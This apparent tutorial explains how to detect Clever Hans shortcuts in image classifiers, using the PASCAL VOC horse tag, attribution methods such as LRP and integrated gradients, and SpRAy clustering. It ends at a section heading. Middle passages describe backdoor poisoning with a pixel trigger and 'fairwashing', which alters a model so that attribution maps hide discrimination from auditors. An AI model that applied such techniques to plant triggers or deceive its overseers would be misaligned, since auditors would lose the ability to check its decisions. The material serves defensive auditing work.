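# Finding and removing Clever Hans behaviour in classifiers with attribution and relevance analysis

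## Clever Hans behaviour and why test accuracy misses it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "car". It learns its rules from many labelled pictures, called the training data. An optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and any cue that predicts the labels can produce this match. If many horse photographs in the training data carry a photographer's copyright notice, the program can label them correctly by detecting the notice. Researchers use the term "Clever Hans behaviour" for correct predictions that rest on a cue unrelated to the task.

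Clever Hans behaviour is named after a horse in Berlin. In the early 1900s its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, gave Hans arithmetic problems, and the horse tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the explanation in 1907. His *Clever Hans* reports 102 trials with large blinders, used because the horse could look past smaller ones, which had misled earlier observers. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where the questioner was visible and in 6% of the 35 where the questioner was certainly out of view. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. After asking for the sum of 3 and 4, he kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Audits of classifiers still use both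 experiments, first removing the suspected cue and then supplying it where it points to a wrong answer.

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not a valid reason for assigning that class. A cue that is a physical trace, such as a watermark, is usually called an artefact. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formalises this by giving each example a class label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, with the pair (*y*, *a*) as its group label. Two classes and a cue that is either present or absent therefore make four groups. The survey defines the attribute as "non-predictive" of the class, which must refer to the task in general, because the attribute may predict the class very well within the training data.

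Disambiguating data are examples in which the cue appears without the class or the class appears without the cue, such as a car image carrying the tag found on horse images. Much of what an auditor can do depends on having such examples. Often none exist, or nobody has identified them because nobody yet suspects the cue.

### What happens inside a network

Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute an answer in stages called layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the numbers that the layer before it produced. Those numbers are the layer's activations. A single unit, or neuron, computes

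$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

which means that it multiplies each incoming activation $a_i$ by a learned weight $w_{ij}$, adds a learned constant $b_j$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\rho$, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer puts out one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. One can cut such a network at any layer and treat the lower part as a feature extractor and the upper part as a head, which classifies from the activations at the cut.

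A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when others change slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss, the average error over the training examples, with respect to the weights to adjust them in small steps that lower the loss. An auditor can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels or activations, which shows what small changes to them would raise the logit. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new, usually smaller dataset, sometimes with the lower layers frozen. The network starts with whatever features it learned from the first dataset.

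Because the loss is averaged over the training examples, a rule that works for 98% of them removes most of the loss, whatever the rule is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that networks tend to use features that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, and leave harder ones unused. For example, a copyright tag looks much the same in every picture, so it is easier to fit than the outline of a horse, which changes with pose and viewpoint.

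### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC

The standard case uses PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without deep layers, on the benchmark's test images. The Fisher vector classifier describes the local patterns around many points of an image, summarises the statistics of those descriptions in one long vector, and feeds the vector into a linear classifier. The two models performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the true horse images above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network. On sheep, the gap was about 25 percentage points.

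Bach and colleagues then computed attribution maps, which score each pixel's contribution to one prediction. For a horse photograph, the deep network's map concentrated on the animal. The Fisher vector model's map concentrated almost entirely on the bottom left corner, which contained a small, easily missed copyright tag. The average of this model's maps over many horse images highlighted the same corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images had such tags, which its users had overlooked for almost a decade.

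A relevance map can only suggest that a model relies on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the equivalent of Pfungst's two experiments. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector model had classified correctly, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The second edit is stronger evidence, because removing something from a picture can lower a score merely by damaging the picture, but such damage is unlikely to make the model classify a car as a horse.

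Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the model relied mainly on the tag, and the evidence supports this for tagged images. But only a fifth of the horse images had the tag, so it cannot by itself explain an average precision of 80%. Many of the remaining photographs came from show-jumping events, and there the maps highlighted hurdles and other parts of the setting, so the tag was one of several cues. The model could learn it even though most horses in the training data had no tag, because only tagged images of something else would count against the rule "tag, therefore horse", and such tags appeared distinctively on horse images.

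The comparison does not prove that deep networks are immune, because the two models differed in more than their architecture. The Fisher vector model learned only from the training part of VOC 2007. The deep network first learned from ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel", and was then fine-tuned on VOC 2012. Lapuschkin and colleagues think it ignored the tag largely because ImageNet had already given it features for the look of horses. They also point to the Fisher vector design, which computes separate vectors for sub-areas of the image and so lets the linear classifier single out a cue that always sits in the same corner. The deep network also relied on a spurious cue, using the artificial padding at the image borders as a sign of aeroplanes.

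### Why the test score stays high

Developers normally split one collection of images at random into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to compute the final score. A cue found throughout the collection therefore appears in all three sets in roughly the same proportion.

A worked example shows how little the usual score can reveal. Suppose a test set holds 500 horses and 500 cars, that 98% of the horses carry a tag, and that 2% of the cars do. A model that looks only for the tag gives these results:

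| Group | Images | Prediction | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 490 | horse | 100% |
| Horse without tag | 10 | car | 0% |
| Car with tag | 10 | horse | 0% |
| Car without tag | 490 | car | 100% |

The model labels 980 of the 1,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 98%. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, is 50%, no better than chance. Worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. A second model that uses the shape of the object and mislabels 5% of the images in every group scores 95% on all three measures. A developer who compares the two models by ordinary accuracy will choose the tag detector instead.

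The arithmetic behind this is simple. Ordinary accuracy weights each group by its share of the images,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g \pi_g A_g,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $A_g$ the accuracy within it. A group that makes up 1% of the test set can therefore cost the model at most one percentage point, however badly the model treats it. Collecting more test images from the same source makes the estimate of 98% more precise and leaves the problem where it was.

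Trained networks come close to this invented model. Delzer and Bender built Squares, a set of small synthetic images whose class depends on whether a little red square is dark or bright. They tied background brightness to class in the same proportions as in the table. Their trained network reached 97.5% accuracy on 200 validation images, but its average group accuracy was 49.7% and its worst group accuracy was 0%. These figures correspond to errors on all four images in which background and class disagreed, and on one other image. On a balanced test set with 400 images per group, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

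Even group accuracies can mislead when the auditor computes them on training images or on very small validation groups. The Squares network scored 100% in every group of its training images, because the two small groups had only eight images each, and it could fit those individually without learning anything general about them. In a second dataset, Delzer and Bender had a network recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious cue. Its worst group accuracy was 38.2% on the larger test set but 50% in validation, where the smallest groups held two images each and so could only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

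The problem was worse in PASCAL VOC than in the table. If every tagged image in the collection shows a horse, the group of tagged images without horses is empty, and its accuracy can't be measured. The Ferrari image with the pasted tag was the first member of that group, and somebody could make it only because they already knew what to paste.

### Planted backdoors and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples look similar to Clever Hans behaviour from the outside. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often with a barely visible, noise-like pattern, so that a particular model gets it wrong. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this pattern has no effect on other samples, whereas a Clever Hans cue is something the model learned from its training data and uses systematically. Pasting the horse tag onto a picture of a car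 also produces a wrong answer, but the tag works because it was in the training data.

A backdoor is closer to Clever Hans behaviour because the model learns to rely on a cue with no bearing on the task, as it does with the horse tag. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel at a fixed position, to training images of several classes and changes their labels to one chosen class. The model then learns to predict that class whenever the trigger appears. Anders and colleagues point out that the trigger in a poisoned image contradicts everything else in the picture, so the model has to learn to let it override the valid features. A natural artefact nearly always appears together with valid signs of the class, as the tag does with a horse, and it usually has a much weaker influence on the model. They therefore expect natural artefacts to be harder to detect. Methods that search a class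 for odd-looking images are also less likely to pick them out, since a tagged image in the horse class still shows a horse.

This distinction depends on knowing which labels are wrong. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. The paper's detection method has to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The difference between a backdoor and a Clever Hans cue is ultimately whether someone added it on purpose or it got in by accident during data collection, and the image files do not record that.

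### Who decides that a cue is spurious

The same limit applies to spuriousness in general. An algorithm can establish that a tag co-occurs with the class "horse" and that a model uses the tag. It cannot determine from this that the model should not use the tag, because the labels are its only definition of the task. Judged by the labels, a tag that appears only on horses is as good a sign of a horse as a mane is.

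Researchers also differ in what they mean by "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of 287 papers, distinguishes four grounds for objecting to a correlation. The most common, given in 44% of the papers, is that the correlation will not generalise to unseen data. The others are that the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers give more than one ground. The horse tag is objectionable on at least three of them, so it is an easy case and perhaps a slightly misleading example to learn from.

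Water is a harder cue to judge. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. Most photographed boats are on water, and people also use the setting when a shape is unclear. The cue may be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures, but it is useless for finding boats in a dry dock. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed the model a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". The correlation in the training data is the same for both uses, so the cue has to be judged by what the classifier is for.

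Recognising a spurious feature sometimes also takes expert knowledge. One of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the model must sort into an early "primordial" stage and a later "growing" one. Of the 576 growing follicles, 459 are large, and of the 931 primordial ones, 776 are small. The stage depends on the number of granulosa cell layers in the follicle, so size is not a valid criterion. But because size seems a sensible measure of growth, an auditor who did not know about the cell layers could see that the model relies on size and find nothing to correct.

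## Computing which parts of an input drove a prediction

The attribution maps that revealed the horse tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of several methods for computing such maps. Each method scores the features $x_i$ of an input $x$ for one output $f(x)$, usually the logit of the class being audited. The scores don't all measure the same thing, so a tag can look important under one method and minor under another.

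### Maps from the gradient

The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which one backward pass computes for all pixels. It measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in each pixel, but an auditor usually wants to know what produced the logit. Gradient maps of deep networks also look noisy, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the image.

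Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature the score $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, this score is $w_i x_i$, the amount the feature adds to the output. But a pixel with the value zero always scores zero. If zero stands for black, the black letters of a copyright notice score zero no matter how much the model relies on them.

Both maps fail when the output has levelled off. Take the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without $x$. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, for example a black image, to the actual input:

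$$E_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar x+t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example this gives 1, which is the whole rise in $f$. In general the scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at many points along the path, which takes many backward passes. The auditor also has to choose the baseline, and a black baseline again gives black pixels a score of zero.

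Grad-CAM works with the activations of a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so each channel of a layer is a coarse grid that records where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the logit over the grid $A^k$ of each channel $k$, and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad M_{uv}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big),$$

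where $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The resulting map is smooth and easy to read, but coarse. A network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels often ends in a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide, and a small tag merges with whatever is next to it.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output $f(x)$ and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it down to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

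$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

LRP divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in shares that add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p=f(x)$. This conservation of relevance holds exactly when the neurons have no bias, the constant $b_j$ in the formula for a neuron. If the denominator includes a bias, the bias absorbs part of the relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that LRP explains the function's output, not its local variation.

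The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. The denominator is then close to zero, and the neuron hands down very large scores of opposite sign. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator $z_j=\sum_k a_k w_{kj}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

This damps the relevance that passes through such neurons, and some relevance is lost on the way. The gamma rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. With $w^+=\max(0,w)$,

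$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j.$$

At $\gamma=0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions fade out, which makes the map less noisy but also hides evidence against the class.

Pixels need a rule of their own because, unlike the activations of a ReLU layer, they have a fixed lower limit $l$ and upper limit $h$, and a value of zero carries information. With $w^-=\min(0,w)$, the input-layer rule is

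$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}-l_i w_{ij}^+-h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj}-l_k w_{kj}^+-h_k w_{kj}^-)}\,R_j.$$

It measures a pixel against black where the weight is positive and against white where it is negative. A black letter can therefore receive relevance from a neuron that responds to darkness.

Practitioners combine these rules within one network. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) did this for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They used the input-layer rule at the pixels, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1 to 0.01 towards the output, and the basic rule in the final layers. These rules can be implemented without a separate program for the backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, by changing the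 local backward rules that the software already applies.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1=2$ for the strength of the tag and $x_2=1$ for the strength of the horse. It has two hidden units, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3$, which the tag raises, and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+3x_2)=1$, which the tag lowers. Its logit for "horse" is $2h_1+h_2=7$.

Under the basic rule, the output passes 6 of its 7 points to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$. Two thirds of $h_1$ comes from the tag, so the tag receives 4 points from it and the horse 2. The value of $h_2$ is $-2+3$, so its point splits into $-2$ for the tag and 3 for the horse. The totals are 2 for the tag and 5 for the horse.

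Setting $\gamma=1$ doubles the positive weights. This changes nothing at the output or at $h_1$, where all the weights are positive. At $h_2$ the contributions become $-2$ and 6, which sum to 4, so the tag gets $-0.5$ and the horse gets 1.5. The tag and the horse now each total 3.5.

| Method | Tag | Horse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 5 | |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 2 | 5 | 7 |
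| LRP, basic rule | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, $\varepsilon=1$ | 1.75 | 2.625 | 4.375 |
| LRP, gamma rule, $\gamma=1$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| LRP, gamma rule, $\gamma\to\infty$ | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 2 | 3 | |

The network, input and prediction are the same in every row, but among the LRP rules the tag's share of the logit ranges from 25% under the epsilon rule to 57% under the gamma rule with a very large $\gamma$. Gradient times input agrees with the basic rule, as expected. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that gradient times input and the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ are equivalent in ReLU networks without biases.

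The last row of the table shows that a feature's relevance can differ from its effect. The output falls from 7 to 5 without the tag, which matches the basic rule's score. Removing the horse lowers it only to 4, rather than the 2 that the rule's score would imply, because $h_2$ can't go below zero. A relevance score is the share of the present output that a chosen rule assigns to a feature, so finding out what the model would do without that feature requires an experiment.

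### Transformers

Many recent image models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information across them in a step called attention. Attention computes $O=AV$, where $V$ holds a vector of values for each patch and $A_{ji}$ is the weight of patch $i$ in the output for patch $j$. The weights also depend on the image, because $A=\mathrm{softmax}(Z)$ with $Z=QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$. Here $Q$ and $K$ are two more sets of vectors computed from the patches, $d_k$ is the dimension of those vectors, and the softmax turns each row of $Z$ into positive weights that sum to one. The basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover the product $AV$, where both factors depend on the image.

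*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies the attention step and the normalisation layers as the main reasons why gradient-based maps of transformers are unreliable. Its remedy for attention is to treat $A$ as constant and send all relevance through $V$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance equally between the two factors instead. Leaving out the small stabilising constant,

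$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{O_{jp}}.$$

The share of relevance that reaches $A$ is passed back through a linear approximation of the softmax, $R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\big)$, and then split equally between $Q$ and $K$. The whole computation takes about as much compute as one backward pass. In tests on three language models and on vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found the relevance maps more faithful to the models' outputs than those of earlier methods.

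Under the equal split, relevance can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the function is identical. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $2\cdot3\cdot4=24$. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any of the three to zero lowers the output by the full 24. On a text model, the older rule with constant $A$ also agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of deleting single words, particularly when applied in the middle and later layers, although AttnLRP had done better on tests that delete or insert many features in order of their score. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the positional encoding,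 the numbers that encode each patch's position, and so violate conservation. This could matter for a tag that always sits in the same corner, since its position is part of the cue.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much access an auditor has to the model. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has to mask parts of the input and measure how the score changes. If gradients are available but the architecture is unusual, integrated gradients is the safest choice because it needs no special rule for each kind of layer. Grad-CAM gives a quick first look at a convolutional network and is good enough for backgrounds and other large regions. LRP suits small artefacts if rules exist for the architecture. It also scores the neurons inside the network, which lets an auditor restrict relevance to chosen channels. The plain gradient is best kept for questions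 about small changes to the input. All these methods explain a single number, which can be a class logit or, for a network without classes, the similarity between two inputs.

The auditor should fix any method's settings before looking at its maps. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying values of $\gamma$ until the map highlights the tag or stops highlighting it. If two quite different methods highlight the same suspicious region, the highlighting is less likely to be due to the choice of rule.

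### What a map cannot show

Maps work best when the cue occupies its own part of the input. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, created such a case by adding a cough at a random point in every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. The network's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) To explain a prediction, they treated the network as a black box, silenced random stretches of the recording in thousands of copies, and fitted a second model to find which tenths of a second mattered. Its importance scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The result is encouraging, but a cough is short and easy to recognise, and every "happy" recording had one.

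A colour cast is hard to find in an attribution map. If all horse photographs are slightly yellow, every pixel carries a little of the cue and no region stands out. A size cue is also hard to find. A model that sorts Delzer and Bender's ovarian follicles by size will probably produce a map that highlights the follicle, and so will a model that correctly counts the cell layers. In both cases the auditor sees relevance on the right object and has no reason to worry.

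Relevance maps are also ambiguous when an artefact overlaps the object. If the photographer's name runs across the horse's flank, relevance there could come from a model that recognises horses or from one that relies on the name. The map shows only where the evidence is, so the auditor has to guess from the picture what it was.

A map also covers only one image. About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs had the tag, so a random sample of ten would contain no tagged images about 11% of the time. If only 1% had the tag, that would rise to 90%. Even looking at many maps may not reveal a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding cue for aeroplanes. It is even harder to see when a model relies on the absence of a cue. A missing tag may raise a model's score for "car", but a car photograph without a tag has no tag pixels to highlight.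 In the small network above, an input of zero gets zero relevance under the basic rule, whatever its weight.

### Maps that survive randomised weights

The best-known criticism of attribution maps is that some of them barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for this dependence in 2018. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

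The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outline comes largely from the factor $x_i$, which is the pixel value in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues add that an edge detector, which uses no model, also produces pictures that look like convincing maps, so a clear outline of a horse is not evidence that the network recognised a horse.

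Several later papers dispute what failing the test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. It uses images of two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlights the object that determines the label and gives a visibly different map for a random network, passing the test as well as the plain gradient does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that random weights change the output of every method it tried that leaves the gradient unmodified.

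Binder and colleagues object to how the randomisation test scores attribution methods. Guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly on it, yet they beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when one blurs the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. One reason for this contradiction is that the test uses the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images look. The index depends on the covariance of the two maps, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score, and this also favours noisy gradient maps. The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Regions with strong activations in the lower layers are likely to dominate the output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should still highlight those regions. Binder and colleagues would keep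 the test only as a pass-or-fail check of whether the map changes at all.

The point about noise is mathematical and seems hard to answer. The blurring comparison is weaker support, and most of the paper's authors had helped to develop LRP. On recordings of drum hits, Bolaños and colleagues found that a deletion-based score gave the top rank to the method that was worst at locating the hits. Researchers still treat passing the randomisation test as evidence that a method is reliable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what its model uses. That doesn't follow, because noise would also pass the test.

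### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can alter the image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that minimises

$$\|E(x')-E^{\text{target}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the map, $E^{\text{target}}$ is any map they liked, $f$ here stands for the whole vector of outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including LRP and integrated gradients. The changes to the pictures were barely visible and no predicted class changed, but a photograph of a dog could receive the map of a cat.

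They explain this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. ReLU units put sharp kinks in this surface, so a tiny step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. To limit this, they replace each ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, but only while computing the map. The gradient map can then change by at most an amount proportional to $\beta$, and values of $\beta$ around 1 worked well. In their tests, smoothing recovered the original maps, and attacks aimed at the smoothed method were much less successful.

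*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) manipulated the model instead. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines what a network does within this slice, but many attribution methods respond mostly to directions that lead out of it. One can therefore build a second model that gives the same outputs on all real data but produces almost any attribution map one chooses.

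Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then includes tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, as a third input and adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{tax}})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for tax, and the map suggests a purely financial decision. Anders and colleagues also manipulated image classifiers so that the maps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

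One defence removes the part of the attribution map that points away from the region where real data lie. It worked well in tests, but estimating that region took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. Changing an applicant's gender and rerunning the classifier would take far less computation, and it shifts the score by the same amount in both versions of the classifier. The altered applicant has to remain possible, so a change to income would also require a change to tax.

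An auditor who trained the model and collected the images does not face such an adversary. The argument still matters, because training also leaves those outward directions undetermined in models that nobody has manipulated, so part of an ordinary attribution map is arbitrary.

### Cues the auditor does not suspect

The best-known attribution audits depended on somebody noticing an odd highlight and understanding it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliable this is. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs, and compared the resulting models with clean ones. Gradient-based maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but did poorly on the blur. They also highlighted the tag, somewhat less strongly,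 in models that did not use it. On images without the cue, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong. In a study with 200 people, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps did not firmly reject the defective models, even when the researchers had told them of possible spurious cues. In practice, a map is best used to confirm a suspicion, on images that contain the suspected cue and for the class it goes with. The paper did not test LRP.

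Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps hold more information than people can see. Using images of simple synthetic shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on each planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model had produced a single integrated-gradients map, and tested it on maps from unseen models. On one dataset it was right at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it, and the map looked unremarkable to a human. On the other dataset, its overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%, where chance is 50%. But training the classifier required 70 models that relied on the same cue and 70 that did not, which an auditor with a single suspect model would not have.

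## Grouping attribution maps across a dataset to find unusual strategies

An auditor who reads attribution maps one at a time may never open an image that contains the cue, or may overlook the cue in an image that does. Tests of the whole model, such as measuring its sensitivity to a chosen concept, don't depend on which images the auditor opens, but they only cover cues somebody has already thought of. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute that developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), presents it on the page *Spectral Relevance Analysis* as a way around both problems. SpRAy computes a map for every image of a class and groups the maps by similarity. If a model recognises most horses by their shape and some by a tag, the maps of the tagged images should resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. The auditor can then examine a few groups instead of hundreds of maps.

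### From maps to groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in 2019. The auditor first picks a class and computes an LRP map of that class's logit for each image in the class. If the auditor mixed several classes, the groups would mostly match the classes.

The maps then need a common shape and a smaller size. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance within each cell, which leaves 400 numbers per map. This speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to small shifts. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

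The next step builds a similarity graph, in which every map is a point and links join similar maps. In the 2019 version, the similarity $s_{ij}$ is 1 if either map is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps, so about six for a class of 300 images. Delzer and Bender describe a variant that keeps the neighbour rule but weights each remaining link by closeness,

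$$s_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the downsized map of image $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

A matrix called the graph Laplacian then reveals how nearly the graph falls apart into separate pieces. Let $S$ hold the similarities, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the row sums $d_i=\sum_j s_{ij}$. The normalised Laplacian is

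$$L=I-D^{-1}S.$$

A list $u$ gives each map a number $u_i$. Multiplying $u$ by $D^{-1}S$ replaces each map's number with the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so $Lu$ contains the difference between each map's number and that average. An eigenvector is a list for which every difference is the same multiple $\lambda$ of the map's own number, $Lu=\lambda u$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Giving all maps the same number makes every difference zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph has two unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number and every difference is still zero, so two eigenvalues are 0.

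Real maps rarely split so cleanly. A few weak links between two groups raise the second eigenvalue slightly above zero. The next eigenvalue corresponds to a split within a tightly connected group and is much larger. The jump between them is called the eigengap, and the number of small eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a symmetric form of the matrix, which has the same eigenvalues.

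The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues also show which map belongs to which group. A matrix with the first $q$ of them as its columns has one row of $q$ numbers for each map, which is the map's position in the spectral embedding. Maps in the same group have nearly the same row. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, can therefore separate the groups even if they had irregular shapes in the original 400-dimensional space.

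The auditor can plot the data in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep near neighbours close together. The distance between two well-separated groups means little in these plots, so they help with browsing but can't replace the eigenvalues. Finally, a person looks at the images and maps in each cluster, works out what they have in common, and decides whether it is a valid reason for predicting the class.

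### Four maps worked by hand

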